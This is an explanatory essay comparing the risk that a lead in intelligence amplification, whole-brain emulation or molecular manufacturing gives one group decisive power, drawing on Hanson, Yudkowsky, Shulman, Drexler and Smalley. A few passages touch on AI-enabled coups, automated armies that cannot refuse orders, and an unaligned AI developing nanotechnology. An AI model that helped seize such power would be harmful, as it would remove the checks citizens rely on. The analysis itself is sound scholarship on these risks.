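The formula assumes that the leader and its rivals follow the same curve, but a small leader also has to make up for its size. A group with 1 per cent of the world's output would have to grow 99-fold to match everyone else, even if everyone else's output stayed constant. That is 6.6 doublings, which would take 133 years at the present pace and a little over three years at six months per doubling. A country with a quarter of the world's output would need only 1.6 doublings.

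No particular size of lead guarantees domination. By the usual estimates, the American economy was at least twice the size of the Soviet one throughout the Cold War, but the United States could not dictate to the Soviet Union because it could destroy American cities in retaliation.

### Genetics, drugs and implants

Rivals could not quickly close a lead in genetic amplification, but output would grow slowly. If output doubles every 20 years, a ten-year lead amounts to a factor of 1.41 in output. If amplified adults halved the doubling time, raising growth to 7 per cent a year, the same lead would amount to a factor of 2. No country that was already among the richest has kept up such growth for long.

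The effect would be much larger among the most intelligent people. Suppose a country raised a million children with an average IQ of 137 and the usual spread. That average is about the most that five rounds of embryo selection could achieve with present scores. About 63,000 of the children would be above 160, compared with roughly 250,000 people worldwide today. About 5,600 would be above 175, compared with 2,300 today. If the normal curve holds that far out, the country would have more people at that level than the rest of the world combined.

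How much power this gave the country would depend on whether a few exceptional people could discover something that a far larger number of very clever people would miss. A single weapon, or a defence against nuclear missiles, could matter more than decades of economic growth, but the formula leaves out such discoveries. Molecular manufacturing is the most common example among people who worry about this.

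The leader would also have to keep the method to itself. One participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* thought the research would suit somewhere like Singapore or Costa Rica, which is advanced enough to do it but might be small enough not to interfere with a big investor. A clinic there would probably sell to foreign parents, who would take their children home, so other countries would share the advantage. A large state that banned exports could keep the method longer, but it would still have to hide it from other countries' biologists while thousands of its own doctors and technicians used it.

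Drugs and implants are easier to copy. Rivals could buy a pill or a device, take it apart and be using their own version on adults within a few years. If capability doubled every five years and rivals were one year behind, the leader would be only 1.15 times as capable as them.

In a 2008 blog debate with Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky considered whether a small group with brain-computer interfaces could gain an edge over the rest of the world. He thought that people who still thought at human speed would have to improve themselves very fast to do so, but he was more willing than Hanson to believe they might manage it. No implant has yet started such a process of self-improvement.

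### Emulated people

A lead in emulating people could grow quickly, because emulated people could multiply as fast as someone found computers to run them. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) cites economic models, some of them Hanson's, in which an economy of emulated people doubles every few weeks. At three weeks per doubling, a leader's economy would grow 256-fold during a 24-week lead.

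Emulated people might also think faster. Yudkowsky imagined a race so close that the winning team had working emulations only one day before anyone else. If they ran at 10,000 times human speed, they could do about 27 years' work in that day, and they would spend some of it making themselves faster still. At a hundredth of human speed, they would do about 14 minutes' work. Yudkowsky did not expect this race to happen. It requires computers far more powerful than today's, and he thought somebody would use such computers to build an AI first.

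Shulman was mainly interested in loyalty. An ordinary dictator depends on soldiers and officials who may change sides, but the employer of an emulated person could save a copy of that person while they were loyal and use it as a template. The employer could put copies through staged temptations and inspect the software directly to see how they reacted. Each approved copy would work for a short time, and a fresh one would replace it before its opinions could change. This would let a government staff an army, a police force and a civil service with people who had the same motives, and even assign one of them to watch each resident.

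The emulated people would have to agree to be deleted, or at least not resist. Shulman thinks some would, either because they would see losing a day's memories as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening, or because they would care more about a cause than about their own survival. He calls a group with this attitude a superorganism.

Such a group might accept wars that nobody else would. Shulman gives the example of two powers, each of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its lost copies once it had built new computers, so the threat of retaliation might not deter it.

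Shulman also explained in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book why a state would have an advantage in developing emulation. The speed of research depends on how much hardware the project has and how many emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. These researchers make the software more efficient, so each unit can run more of them. If efficiency rises in proportion to all the research done so far, the number of researchers doubles at a steady rate, and ten times the hardware makes it double ten times as fast. A government that gave the project its data centres would therefore shorten *D*. If improvements became harder to find, as they usually do, the extra hardware would still help, but growth would gradually slow.

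He expected any government that understood this to nationalise a private company with working emulations. If the government failed to notice, the company could raise money by selling music, games and books that its emulated staff had made at high speed, without telling buyers who had made them.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson thought Shulman had misunderstood the economics. He argued that a company making cheap emulations would earn a profit, but that rivals could also pay for research, and the company would lose rental income whenever it used its emulations itself. The economist James Miller added that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow as much as it needed. Shulman replied that until the secret got out, only the leader would have cheap emulated researchers, so it would get far more research for the same money. He also doubted that lenders would be safe, since a borrower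 who gained enough power could ignore the courts.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman's paper, Hanson denied that shared values would make a group easy to co-ordinate. Families and small teams often share values, but nations do so much less, even though unity brings large gains in war. Even people with identical values can fail to co-ordinate. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. An employer who keeps going back to a single template would lose much of this learning. Hanson thought that contracts and property rights could secure most of the same gains at less cost.

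His point about learning matters more for a laboratory than for a police force, because a guard can do much the same job each day but researchers who lose their memories every evening will not discover much. A government could let its researchers learn and use frequently replaced copies to watch them, although the guards might then not understand what the researchers were doing.

Hanson accepted that a country leading in emulation could come to dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. Britain had an enormous empire, but it never had the other great powers at its mercy, and several overtook it within about a century.

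### How suddenly emulation might arrive

Hanson's view is more plausible if the first emulations are slow and expensive, and Shulman's if they are fast and cheap. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) reports a simulation of 100,000 possible futures to see which was more likely. Sandberg drew random values for the computing power an emulation needs, the project's budget, how fast hardware improves, and the time researchers take to learn to scan a brain and interpret the scan. He then counted how many emulations a million dollars could run at once when the technology arrived. A million dollars is roughly the cost at which an emulated worker begins to compete with a human one.

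In 56 per cent of the futures in which emulation arrived, computing power was the last obstacle. A million dollars would then pay for at most one emulation, and perhaps only a thousandth of one. Society would also have some warning, because researchers would already have emulated smaller animals.

In another 35 per cent of outcomes, neuroscience was the last obstacle, and in the rest it was scanning. By then hardware might have improved for decades without any emulations to run on it, so one discovery could suddenly produce a huge number of emulated people, perhaps in a field that everyone had stopped watching. In the most extreme quarter of outcomes, a million dollars could pay to run several billion of them. Sandberg questions how seriously to take these extremes, and the results depend heavily on his guesses about how difficult each step is.

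This is why Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while computers are slower. They also suggest, with less confidence, that it would be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the first emulated population would then be larger. Presumably a larger population would make it harder for copies of one person to dominate.

They also think the danger depends on computer security. If owners can protect their machines, a leader has to buy or build its hardware, which takes time and attracts attention. If computing power is easy to steal, the first group with fast emulations could take over other people's machines to run more copies. A rival could also steal the emulations, which would quickly end the lead.

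AI may make much of this irrelevant. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* judges that emulated people are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. If so, the first country to emulate a person would gain little over a rival that already had good AI. Emulation could give a decisive strategic advantage only if something had stopped AI but not emulation research.

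### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, a lead of about four years. Its stock grew from about nine bombs in mid-1946 to about 50 in mid-1948, doubling every ten months. At that rate, the formula gives a four-year lead an advantage of nearly 30 times. The actual advantage was greater, because the Soviet Union had no bombs.

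Even so, the United States did not come close to ruling the world. During those four years the Soviet Union imposed communist governments on much of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. American planners doubted that a few dozen bombs would defeat such a large country, and the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe in the meantime. Threatening to destroy a foreign city with nuclear weapons would also have given the United States little control over what people there did from day to day.

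The American government also did not want to use its advantage in this way. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union first, as Miller reminded Hanson, but the government proposed international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. Nobody knows whether a more ruthless government could have won a lasting victory by attacking early and continuing to build bombs while the Soviet Union was in disarray. The monopoly is therefore better evidence that a leader may hold back than that such a lead is harmless.

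Secrecy failed too. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the American design. Shulman noted that the project had kept its secrets better from Nazi Germany, because some of its scientists sympathised with communism and almost none with the Nazis. The Americans also did not know how long their lead would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

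An amplified group might have the same difficulty. It would have to decide whether to use its advantage without knowing how close its rivals were, and its cleverest members might be the ones who objected.

### Engelbart's tools

To test whether a small group could take over by improving its own ability to improve, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the tools secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries.

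The closest real example Hanson knew was Engelbart, who planned to use computers to make his team better at improving computers. Engelbart understood what such tools would look like long before most people did. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, linked documents, shared editing and video calls. But the tools did not make his team far more productive, even at making tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have changed this, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of makers and users.

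Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's method could not feed back into itself strongly enough. A word processor saves retyping, but most of the work of writing is thinking. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of the work that his tools made easier, an expected gain of 20 per cent would be only 2 per cent.

Even a large first gain may lead to only small further ones. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a team becomes 50 per cent more productive, which leads to a further gain of 10 per cent and then one of 1 per cent. Together these make the team about 1.67 times as productive, which is not nearly enough against a world with a thousand times as many people. The team also depends on outsiders for most of its progress. If it produces only 1 per cent of the advances it uses, a 50 per cent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by half a per cent.

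Yudkowsky added that no software had ever made an average user as capable as Engelbart, and that doing so would probably require rewiring the brain. Strong amplification would do something like this, so Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence about genetics or advanced implants than about computer tools. But people amplified in these ways would still depend on outsiders, as Yudkowsky argued. If they did a tenth of the research their country relied on, and amplification tripled their output, the country's research would grow by only 20 per cent.

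Engelbart was not trying to dominate anyone, and he demonstrated his inventions in public. Yudkowsky observed that Engelbart did not take over the world, even though the mouse eventually spread across it. The example shows that an early lead in tools can fail to grow, but it is little evidence of what a secretive group with the same lead would have done.

Yudkowsky's example of a successful takeover was the human brain, which gave our ancestors power over every other animal. Hanson agreed that the outcome was very unequal, but thought it happened because chimpanzees could not copy what humans knew. Farming and industry spread more evenly because people could learn them from one another. Amplified people would be much more like early industrialists, at least at first, since others could talk to them, work with them and read what they wrote. If their ideas became too difficult for anyone else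 to follow, Yudkowsky's comparison would fit better.

### What a leader would depend on

A small group can conquer a large population if it finds allies. When Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous soldiers on his side, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. A few thousand amplified people would likewise need others to fight, govern and keep the economy running for them. They might be unusually good at persuading people to help, but those people could later stop helping.

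Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this safeguard by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse orders. Copies of a loyal emulated person could do the same. Genetically enhanced people would still need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, unless they also controlled such AI or emulations.

Amplified people could also leave the country that amplified them. Germany was among the leading countries in physics until the Nazis drove out many of its best scientists, some of whom then helped the United States build the bomb. A government that forced amplified children to work on weapons would give them a good reason to emigrate or pass secrets to its enemies. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that a government willing to force people to use amplification might also force them to do dangerous research, but that kind of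 coercion is harder when the people being coerced are cleverer than their guards.

Emulated people could not emigrate so easily, but they would depend on chips and electricity. Yudkowsky thought that someone given a modern computer and software in 1950, but no knowledge of later science, could not have used them to take over the world, because nobody then had the factories to make more computers like it. No country today makes the most advanced chips without foreign machinery or materials. Suppliers could cut off a rival that was about to gain power over them, if they noticed in time.

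A state programme would avoid some of these weaknesses. A state already has money and an army, can keep much of its research secret, and can take over data centres. It might also protect an early cohort of amplified people from competitors and give them a common purpose. But other states would notice, and Miller predicted that once emulation looked achievable, the United States and China would each take large risks to win, even if both would have preferred to go slowly. A country with nuclear weapons might also threaten war before a rival's lead became too large to challenge.

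Hanson thought such predictions could cause the war they described, because people who expect a fight to the death prepare for one. He argued that emulation, unlike nuclear weapons, would be useful in peacetime, so countries would adopt it as they adopt other technology that lowers costs. Shulman agreed that peace was possible but wanted treaties backed by inspections, because countries might gain less from trade once emulated workers were cheaper than foreign ones.

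He thought emulated people could carry out the inspections. Two states that distrusted each other would each supply copies for joint teams, which would search both countries for forbidden research. Any member could raise the alarm, and the teams could send only short, public messages. Both states would regularly replace the inspectors with earlier saved versions, so none could take military secrets home.

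## Molecular nanotechnology as a second case of a dangerous lead

Some people fear that the first country to have molecular manufacturing might dominate the rest, even if nobody ever built general AI. Others fear a lead in human intelligence amplification for the same reason. Molecular manufacturing would use programmable machines to build products, including copies of the machines, molecule by molecule. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986).

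### How it differs from ordinary nanotechnology

Most of what people now call nanotechnology uses large machines to make small, simple things. *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), gives the example of particles that block ultraviolet light, which manufacturers make by a special process and mix into otherwise ordinary sunscreen. Manufacturers can rarely send detailed instructions down to that scale, so the products are usually uniform, repetitive or random. Some of the particles may be toxic, but Phoenix and Treder thought they were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found arguments that nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe only for the kind Drexler proposed.

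Drexler and others expect molecular manufacturing to use huge numbers of small machines working together in a "nanofactory", which would turn simple chemicals into finished products under computer control. Phoenix calculated in 2005 that a desktop nanofactory weighing about a kilogram could copy itself in a few hours, and that manufacturing would take roughly 200 kilowatt-hours of energy per kilogram of product. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, that is $30 per kilogram, plus perhaps a few dollars for raw materials. A second nanofactory would cost no more than any other product of the same weight made by the first, whereas an advanced chip factory costs billions of dollars.

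### Thirty-six doublings in ten hours

The machines would have to copy themselves because one alone would be too slow to be useful. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms, so a machine that placed a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to assemble it. Assembling it in an hour would take about 14 million billion machines, and the only way to make that many would be to have them build one another.

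Drexler's example, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) reprint in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, begins with one machine of a billion atoms in a bottle of chemicals.

1. The machine places a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.
2. If only the first machine made copies, it would make 36 in ten hours.
3. But every copy also makes copies, so the number doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there are 2<sup>36</sup> machines, or about 69 billion.

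If they were made of carbon, the 69 billion machines would together weigh about 1.4 milligrams. If the chemicals did not run out, the machines would keep copying themselves and weigh a tonne a little over eight hours later. Some bacteria copy themselves about as fast, but their growth stops when they run out of food.

When doubling times are this short, a small head start becomes a large advantage. At 1,000 seconds per doubling, a one-hour lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 12. Phoenix and Treder, who admit to speculating, suggest that doubling a nanofactory together with its power supply and other equipment would take a few days. At three days per doubling, a one-week lead gives a factor of 5, and a 30-day lead gives a factor of about 1,000.

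The lead would not last, because each country would eventually run short of energy, land or materials. Suppose two countries each start with a one-kilogram nanofactory and can each support a million tonnes of them. Getting there takes 30 doublings, or 90 days. A country that started 30 days early would be about 1,000 times ahead for two months. Its rival would then begin to catch up and draw level on day 120. The leader would therefore have a few months to use its advantage.

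### Moving first

Drexler wrote in *Engines of Creation* that a leader could begin using that time without waiting for new inventions, by making weapons it already understood from better materials and in far greater numbers. He thought a ban would give the lead to whoever ignored the ban, so he wanted democracies to stay ahead, co-operate with one another and develop defences.

*Unbounding the Future* (1991), which Drexler wrote with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, contains a scenario in which no great power seems particularly hostile. Japan builds the first molecular manipulator and keeps the details secret, and Europe and the United States soon follow. The three have been allies for years, but they quarrel over trade, and their military planners have to consider what the others could do as well as what they intend. In war games, the planners keep finding ways for a technologically superior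 power to move first, safely, against all its opponents. Defences look possible in principle, but nobody could build them in time. The story ends while the governments are still negotiating.

Phoenix and Treder describe how fear of such a move could bring it about. If every country expects the winner to disarm the others, each has a reason to strike as soon as it can. A country that acquires the technology and has not been attacked can infer that it is first, and that it may not be first for long. Phoenix and Treder thought even a few months' lead could be decisive and the resulting struggle might produce a global dictator. But a country can infer that it is first only if any country that got there earlier would have attacked. The United States knew it was the first country with atomic bombs, and it did not attack the Soviet Union.

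The physicist Mark Gubrud thought a decisive lead in nanotechnology was unlikely. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), he argued that its cost would fall steeply with time, so a country that could not afford a crash programme might be only a little behind one that could. He also argued that nuclear weapons would keep deterring attacks until nanotechnology was very refined, and that a country that felt threatened could build more of them. He doubted that democratic leaders would start a war with a large power that had not provoked them.

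Gubrud was still pessimistic, because he expected the fear of a decisive lead to start an arms race even if nobody gained such a lead. Once two rivals had the technology, one that fell a single round of copying behind would be at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage, so neither could safely wait while the other built up its forces. He wanted treaties with intrusive inspections and, eventually, a single international security system.

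Even if several countries got the technology at more or less the same time, as he expects, one could still gain a large lead. At three days per doubling, two rivals would have to start within three days of each other to stay within a factor of two, and competing research programmes rarely finish that close together.

However, military power depends on more than manufacturing capacity. Phoenix and Treder expected software to be most of the work in developing any weapon that has to respond to its surroundings, and a factory that doubles every three days does not speed up programming. If people have to write and test the software, a lead of a few months in manufacturing might give little military advantage. AI that could write and test it would remove much of this delay.

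Phoenix and Treder also thought deterrence would be less stable than in the Cold War, which had only two main powers. Nuclear programmes are slow, expensive and fairly easy to detect, whereas someone could smuggle a tiny nanofactory across a border and use it to build larger ones. Countries that could make everything at home would also trade less, which would remove one of their reasons for keeping the peace.

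A large build-up would be much harder to hide than the first nanofactory. In the example of the two countries, the last doubling would use about 100 terawatt-hours in three days, which is 40 per cent of the electricity the world generates in that time. Solar panels as efficient as today's would have to cover an area about the size of Belgium to supply it. Rivals with satellites would see this, though they might have only days to respond.

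### Citizens a state no longer needs

A government with this technology might also gain more power over its own people. Drexler observed in *Engines of Creation* that states have needed most of their citizens as workers, or as parents of future workers. If self-replicating machines did the manufacturing and AI replaced the engineers and administrators, a state could discard anyone it chose and still prosper. Gubrud feared that undemocratic governments might treat former workers as "surplus", with results ranging from harsh paternalism to mass deportation and genocide.

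Citizens have leverage over a ruler because workers can strike, which costs the ruler income, and because soldiers and police can refuse orders. Molecular manufacturing would mainly weaken the leverage from strikes. A loyal automated army, one of the dangers of AI discussed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, could remove the leverage from refusing orders, so the two together are more dangerous than either alone.

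Losing economic leverage does not by itself lead to oppression. Pensioners in democracies keep their votes after they stop working, and parties compete for those votes. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, even though its government receives large oil revenues that require few workers. Several Gulf monarchies with similar revenues never became democracies. This suggests that the institutions a country has when the technology arrives would matter a great deal.

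Ownership of the nanofactories would also matter. A household that could make its own goods would depend less on employers and the state. But a single unrestricted nanofactory would let even an unskilled owner make any weapon in its repertoire, so most governments would want to keep such machines out of private hands. As a compromise, Phoenix and Treder propose that the public assemble products from tiny ready-made blocks that lack the most dangerous capabilities.

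### Smalley's objections and Drexler's answers

All of this depends on whether molecular manufacturing is possible. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, wrote in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world" and gave two reasons.

- **Fat fingers.** To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to control every atom near the place where it happens. It would need many manipulators there at once, and these are themselves made of atoms, so they would not fit.
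- **Sticky fingers.** The atoms of a manipulator would bond to the atom it was carrying, so the manipulator often could not let go in the right place.

Freitas and Merkle note that these are objections to mechanically guided chemistry, not to self-replication. But if either objection were sound, Drexler's machines could not build anything, including copies of themselves.

Drexler replied in 2003 in an open letter on the website of the Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded to promote and study nanotechnology. He wrote that he had never proposed machines with fingers for handling individual atoms. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position and let ordinary chemistry form the bonds. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, do this without fingers. So do ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins.

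Smalley answered in December 2003 in *Chemical & Engineering News*, which printed the exchange as a "Point-Counterpoint". By the Foresight Institute's account, he now agreed that a machine could use something like enzymes or ribosomes as tools, but he argued that such tools need water, which would rule out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. In June 2004, Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemical synthesis requires water, according to the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*.

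Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since ribosomes work. Smalley's more general doubt was harder to answer. An enzyme holds two molecules together, but its shape and electric charges also help the right reaction happen and prevent others. A stiff machine working without water would need another way to get the same control, and nobody had demonstrated one that was fast and reliable.

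### The National Research Council's review

Congress asked the US National Research Council to assess whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into structures, could be used in manufacturing. The council's report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), concluded that it could, for materials and simple devices. The report also considered the much more ambitious systems Drexler had in mind, and concluded that their eventual speed, error rates and efficiency could not be "reliably predicted at this time".

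Some of the evidence the committee gathered supports Drexler. The protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis works in a non-watery environment, which counts against Smalley's argument about water. In 2000, researchers used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. Four years later, an Australian team placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. These experiments were slow and difficult, and the committee saw a "vast gulf" between such work and mass production.

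Errors are a large part of that gulf. Drexler's example machine has a billion atoms, so if it misplaced one atom in a million, each copy would contain about 1,000 errors. The copies would introduce more errors when they reproduced. A working system would need a far lower error rate, or some way to find and discard bad parts.

The committee compared Drexler's calculations with the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and with plans for space elevators. Sputnik reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theory. That seems a fair response to a proposal that breaks no known law of physics but lacks instructions for building the first machine.

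### Runaway copies and deliberate misuse

Drexler warned in 1986 that self-copying machines might escape and consume living things to make more of themselves, a danger that became known as "grey goo". He and Phoenix argued in a 2004 paper that such an accident was easy to avoid. A nanofactory could copy itself only when someone supplied it with chemicals, power and instructions. To survive in the wild, a machine would also have to move, find raw materials, process them and carry its own complete blueprint. Nanofactories would need almost none of these abilities, so nobody would add them by accident.

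Phoenix and Drexler worried more about deliberate misuse. Somebody could still design a self-copying machine that operates in the wild, although it would have no apparent commercial value and would be a poor weapon for most purposes. A government using nanofactories to arm itself is a more likely danger, because it requires no malfunction and many governments would want to do it.

### What existed by late 2026

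As of December 2026, no laboratory was publicly known to have built a nanofactory, or any artificial machine that could copy itself by positioning molecules. Umbrello and Baum (2018) wrote in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* that molecular manufacturing did not exist and might not be feasible, and both statements were still true. Snodin (2021) judged in *Nanotechnology* that the products of current research were not a global catastrophic risk, but that a mature form of the technology could allow extremely powerful surveillance and highly destructive weapons.

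Chemists had made simple versions of some of the parts. In 2013 a team led by David Leigh at the University of Manchester described a small artificial molecule that joined amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does. It took about 12 hours to add each one, whereas a ribosome adds around 20 a second.

Protein design had advanced much further. In a 1981 paper, Drexler proposed designing new proteins as the first step towards molecular machines, which nobody could do at the time. In 2022 the biochemist David Baker's laboratory reported designing proteins that assembled themselves into an axle inside a ring, but had no engine to turn them. In 2023 the same laboratory described RFdiffusion, an AI program that designs new proteins. Tests confirmed that some of these proteins bound to their intended targets.

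Protein design removes one obstacle on the route to molecular nanotechnology that Drexler proposed in 1981, but several harder ones remain. A protein that sticks to a target is useful as a drug or a sensor, but a molecular factory would also need parts that grip, move and release other molecules in a programmed order, millions of times without failing.

### Whether AI should come first

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argued that AI should come before molecular nanotechnology, provided the AI was aligned. An aligned AI could help people deal with nanotechnology and everything that followed. If nanotechnology came first, people who survived it would still have to face AI, and nanotechnology would not help them align it. Nanotechnology would probably make alignment more urgent, because much cheaper computing power would let people build an AI with less understanding of how it worked.

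Yudkowsky also doubted the usual plan of building defences against nanotechnology before anyone could build weapons with it. Defence often takes more sophistication than attack. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion.

AI is now far ahead of molecular manufacturing, so the order he preferred looks likely. His argument is little reassurance if the AI is not aligned, because people would then face a dangerous AI that might also invent dangerous nanotechnology. He imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person and gets from designing proteins to having molecular nanotechnology in about a week. AI can now predict the shapes of most proteins and design new ones. This has not led to molecular nanotechnology, but these systems are nothing like the mind he described.

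Forethought expects AI to speed up research enormously, and counts molecular nanotechnology, which it calls "atomically precise manufacturing", among the many technologies that might follow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes living cells as proof that some forms of it are possible, and suggests that biologists could start from the cell's own machinery and gradually make it less natural. Cells are good evidence that molecular machines can copy themselves, but weaker evidence that such machines could make computers or aircraft parts.

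Production could also copy itself without molecular machines. Forethought expects that if AI-controlled robots could mine materials, build factories and make more robots, output could double every few years or even months, and perhaps faster later. Gubrud similarly noted in 1997 that any fully automated production system could in principle reproduce itself. If output doubled every six months, a one-year lead would mean four times the output. That is far less than Drexler's machines would give, but it could still be decisive for a country that was already strong, and it could be achieved even if Smalley was right.

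### How the case compares with amplification

A temporary lead in either molecular manufacturing or intelligence amplification could become permanent power over others. The two differ in how fast the lead would grow and in what the leader would have to do to use it.

| | Genetic amplification | Emulated people | Molecular manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress by late 2026 | Parents can buy a weak form | Partial models of a fly | Simple parts, no working system |
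| Time for capability to double | Probably decades | Weeks, in some economic models | Hours or days, by its advocates' estimates |
| What the leader gains first | Cleverer people | Cheap and possibly loyal workers | Goods and weapons |
| How a rival catches up | Copies the method and waits for children to grow up | Steals or develops an emulation and finds computers | Steals or develops one nanofactory |
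| Who could refuse to help | Amplified people, soldiers and officials | The copies, unless their owner selects them for loyalty | Designers and soldiers, unless AI replaces them |

A country with nanofactories could make weapons directly, using machines that can't refuse orders, whereas a country with amplified citizens would still need them to invent something decisive and other people to build and use it. The argument about a dangerous lead is therefore stronger for molecular manufacturing than for genetic amplification, if the technology works as Drexler expects. But the evidence that it will work is much weaker than the evidence for genetic amplification. Five rounds of embryo selection would mostly extend methods that already work in animals, while nobody has built even a crude nanofactory.

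Each technology could also lead to the other. Amplified scientists might solve the problems that have held up molecular manufacturing for forty years. Yudkowsky thought molecular nanotechnology was the most likely way to scan a brain in enough detail to emulate it. Phoenix and Treder worried that people might use nanotechnology to amplify themselves to an extreme degree while keeping their competitive drives, which is close to what Vinge feared from a "sinister elite". If either technology produced the other, a country with a lead in one could soon have a lead in both.

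## Whether greater intelligence brings better judgment and restraint

The danger of a lead in amplification or nanotechnology depends partly on the character of the people who have it. If intelligence reliably made people wiser and kinder, amplified people might use power better than anyone does now. In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu doubted that intelligence has this effect. They argued that raising intelligence without raising moral concern would endanger everyone, even if no group had a lead, because it would give more people the means of mass killing.

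### Why harm is easier than help

Their argument runs as follows.

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and eventually individuals become able to kill millions of people. Amplification would speed this up.
3. In a huge population a few people will want to do it, unless nearly everybody becomes more moral.
4. Nobody is likely to find a way of improving people's morals that much any time soon.
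5. Until somebody does, faster science is in one respect a change for the worse.

Persson and Savulescu, in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013), support the first step, that it is easier to harm than to help, with the example of driving. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Staying alive depends on countless conditions. A killer has to remove only one of them, while a rescuer restores one for the moment and the others may still fail. In the extreme case, a person might one day end all life on Earth, but nobody can ensure that life will never end.

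John Harris, a British bioethicist, called the first step "manifestly absurd" in a 2011 reply. He pointed out that a vaccine can prevent a disease permanently, so the lives it saves keep adding up. Persson and Savulescu answered that the campaign against smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas a deliberate release of the virus could start a worldwide epidemic far more quickly. They are right about speed, but the benefits Harris describes can be very large. Smallpox was killing about two million people a year in the late 1960s. At that rate, its eradication has saved nearly 100 million lives, more than most wars have killed. Slow benefits can outweigh quick harms as long as humanity survives, so Persson and Savulescu's argument is strongest for catastrophes that would leave no survivors.

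Harris also objected that stupidity and incompetence are dangerous. Persson and Savulescu agreed, and said they had concentrated on malice because they wanted to show the need for moral enhancement, which means making people more moral through education, drugs, genes or other means. Their concession helps the case for amplification, because cleverer people would presumably have fewer accidents with dangerous technology, and this might outweigh the extra danger from the malicious few.

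The two sides are closer on policy than they first appear. Persson and Savulescu deny that they want to halt amplification, because amplified scientists might be needed to discover how moral enhancement works. The 2008 paper had given a reason not to support amplification until moral enhancement was ready. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, reply on similar grounds that delaying amplification may also delay moral enhancement.

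The third step is demanding because if amplification made ten times as many people able to cause a catastrophe, the share of them who wanted to would have to fall by 90 per cent just to keep the number of dangerous people the same.

Benson-Tilsen gives a more general version of the worry in the "More capable but not wiser" section of *HIA and X-risk part 2*. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength would be a disaster, but would do little damage if they also gained an adult's self-control. Raising IQ might have a similar effect on humanity if it adds capability without wisdom, to the extent that wisdom is independent of IQ.

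### Cooperation

Much of the evidence on intelligence and restraint comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used these payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 points each | 12 for you, 50 for the other |
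| You defect | 50 for you, 12 for the other | 25 points each |

After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance that the same pair would play another. Two players who always cooperate can expect 192 points each. A player who defects against someone who never forgives gets 50 points at once and can expect 75 more, for a total of 125. Defecting therefore gains 2 points in the first round but loses an expected 69 over the rounds that follow.

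Proto and colleagues gave students at the University of Warwick a reasoning test, then divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them why. Both cooperated about equally often at first, but as they played more games with new partners, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40 per cent in the lower-scoring ones. Much of the difference came from lower scorers who defected right after both players had cooperated, spoiling a profitable arrangement to gain 2 points. In mixed groups, cooperation rose over time and both kinds of student ended up earning similar amounts, so the higher scorers do not seem to have exploited the others.

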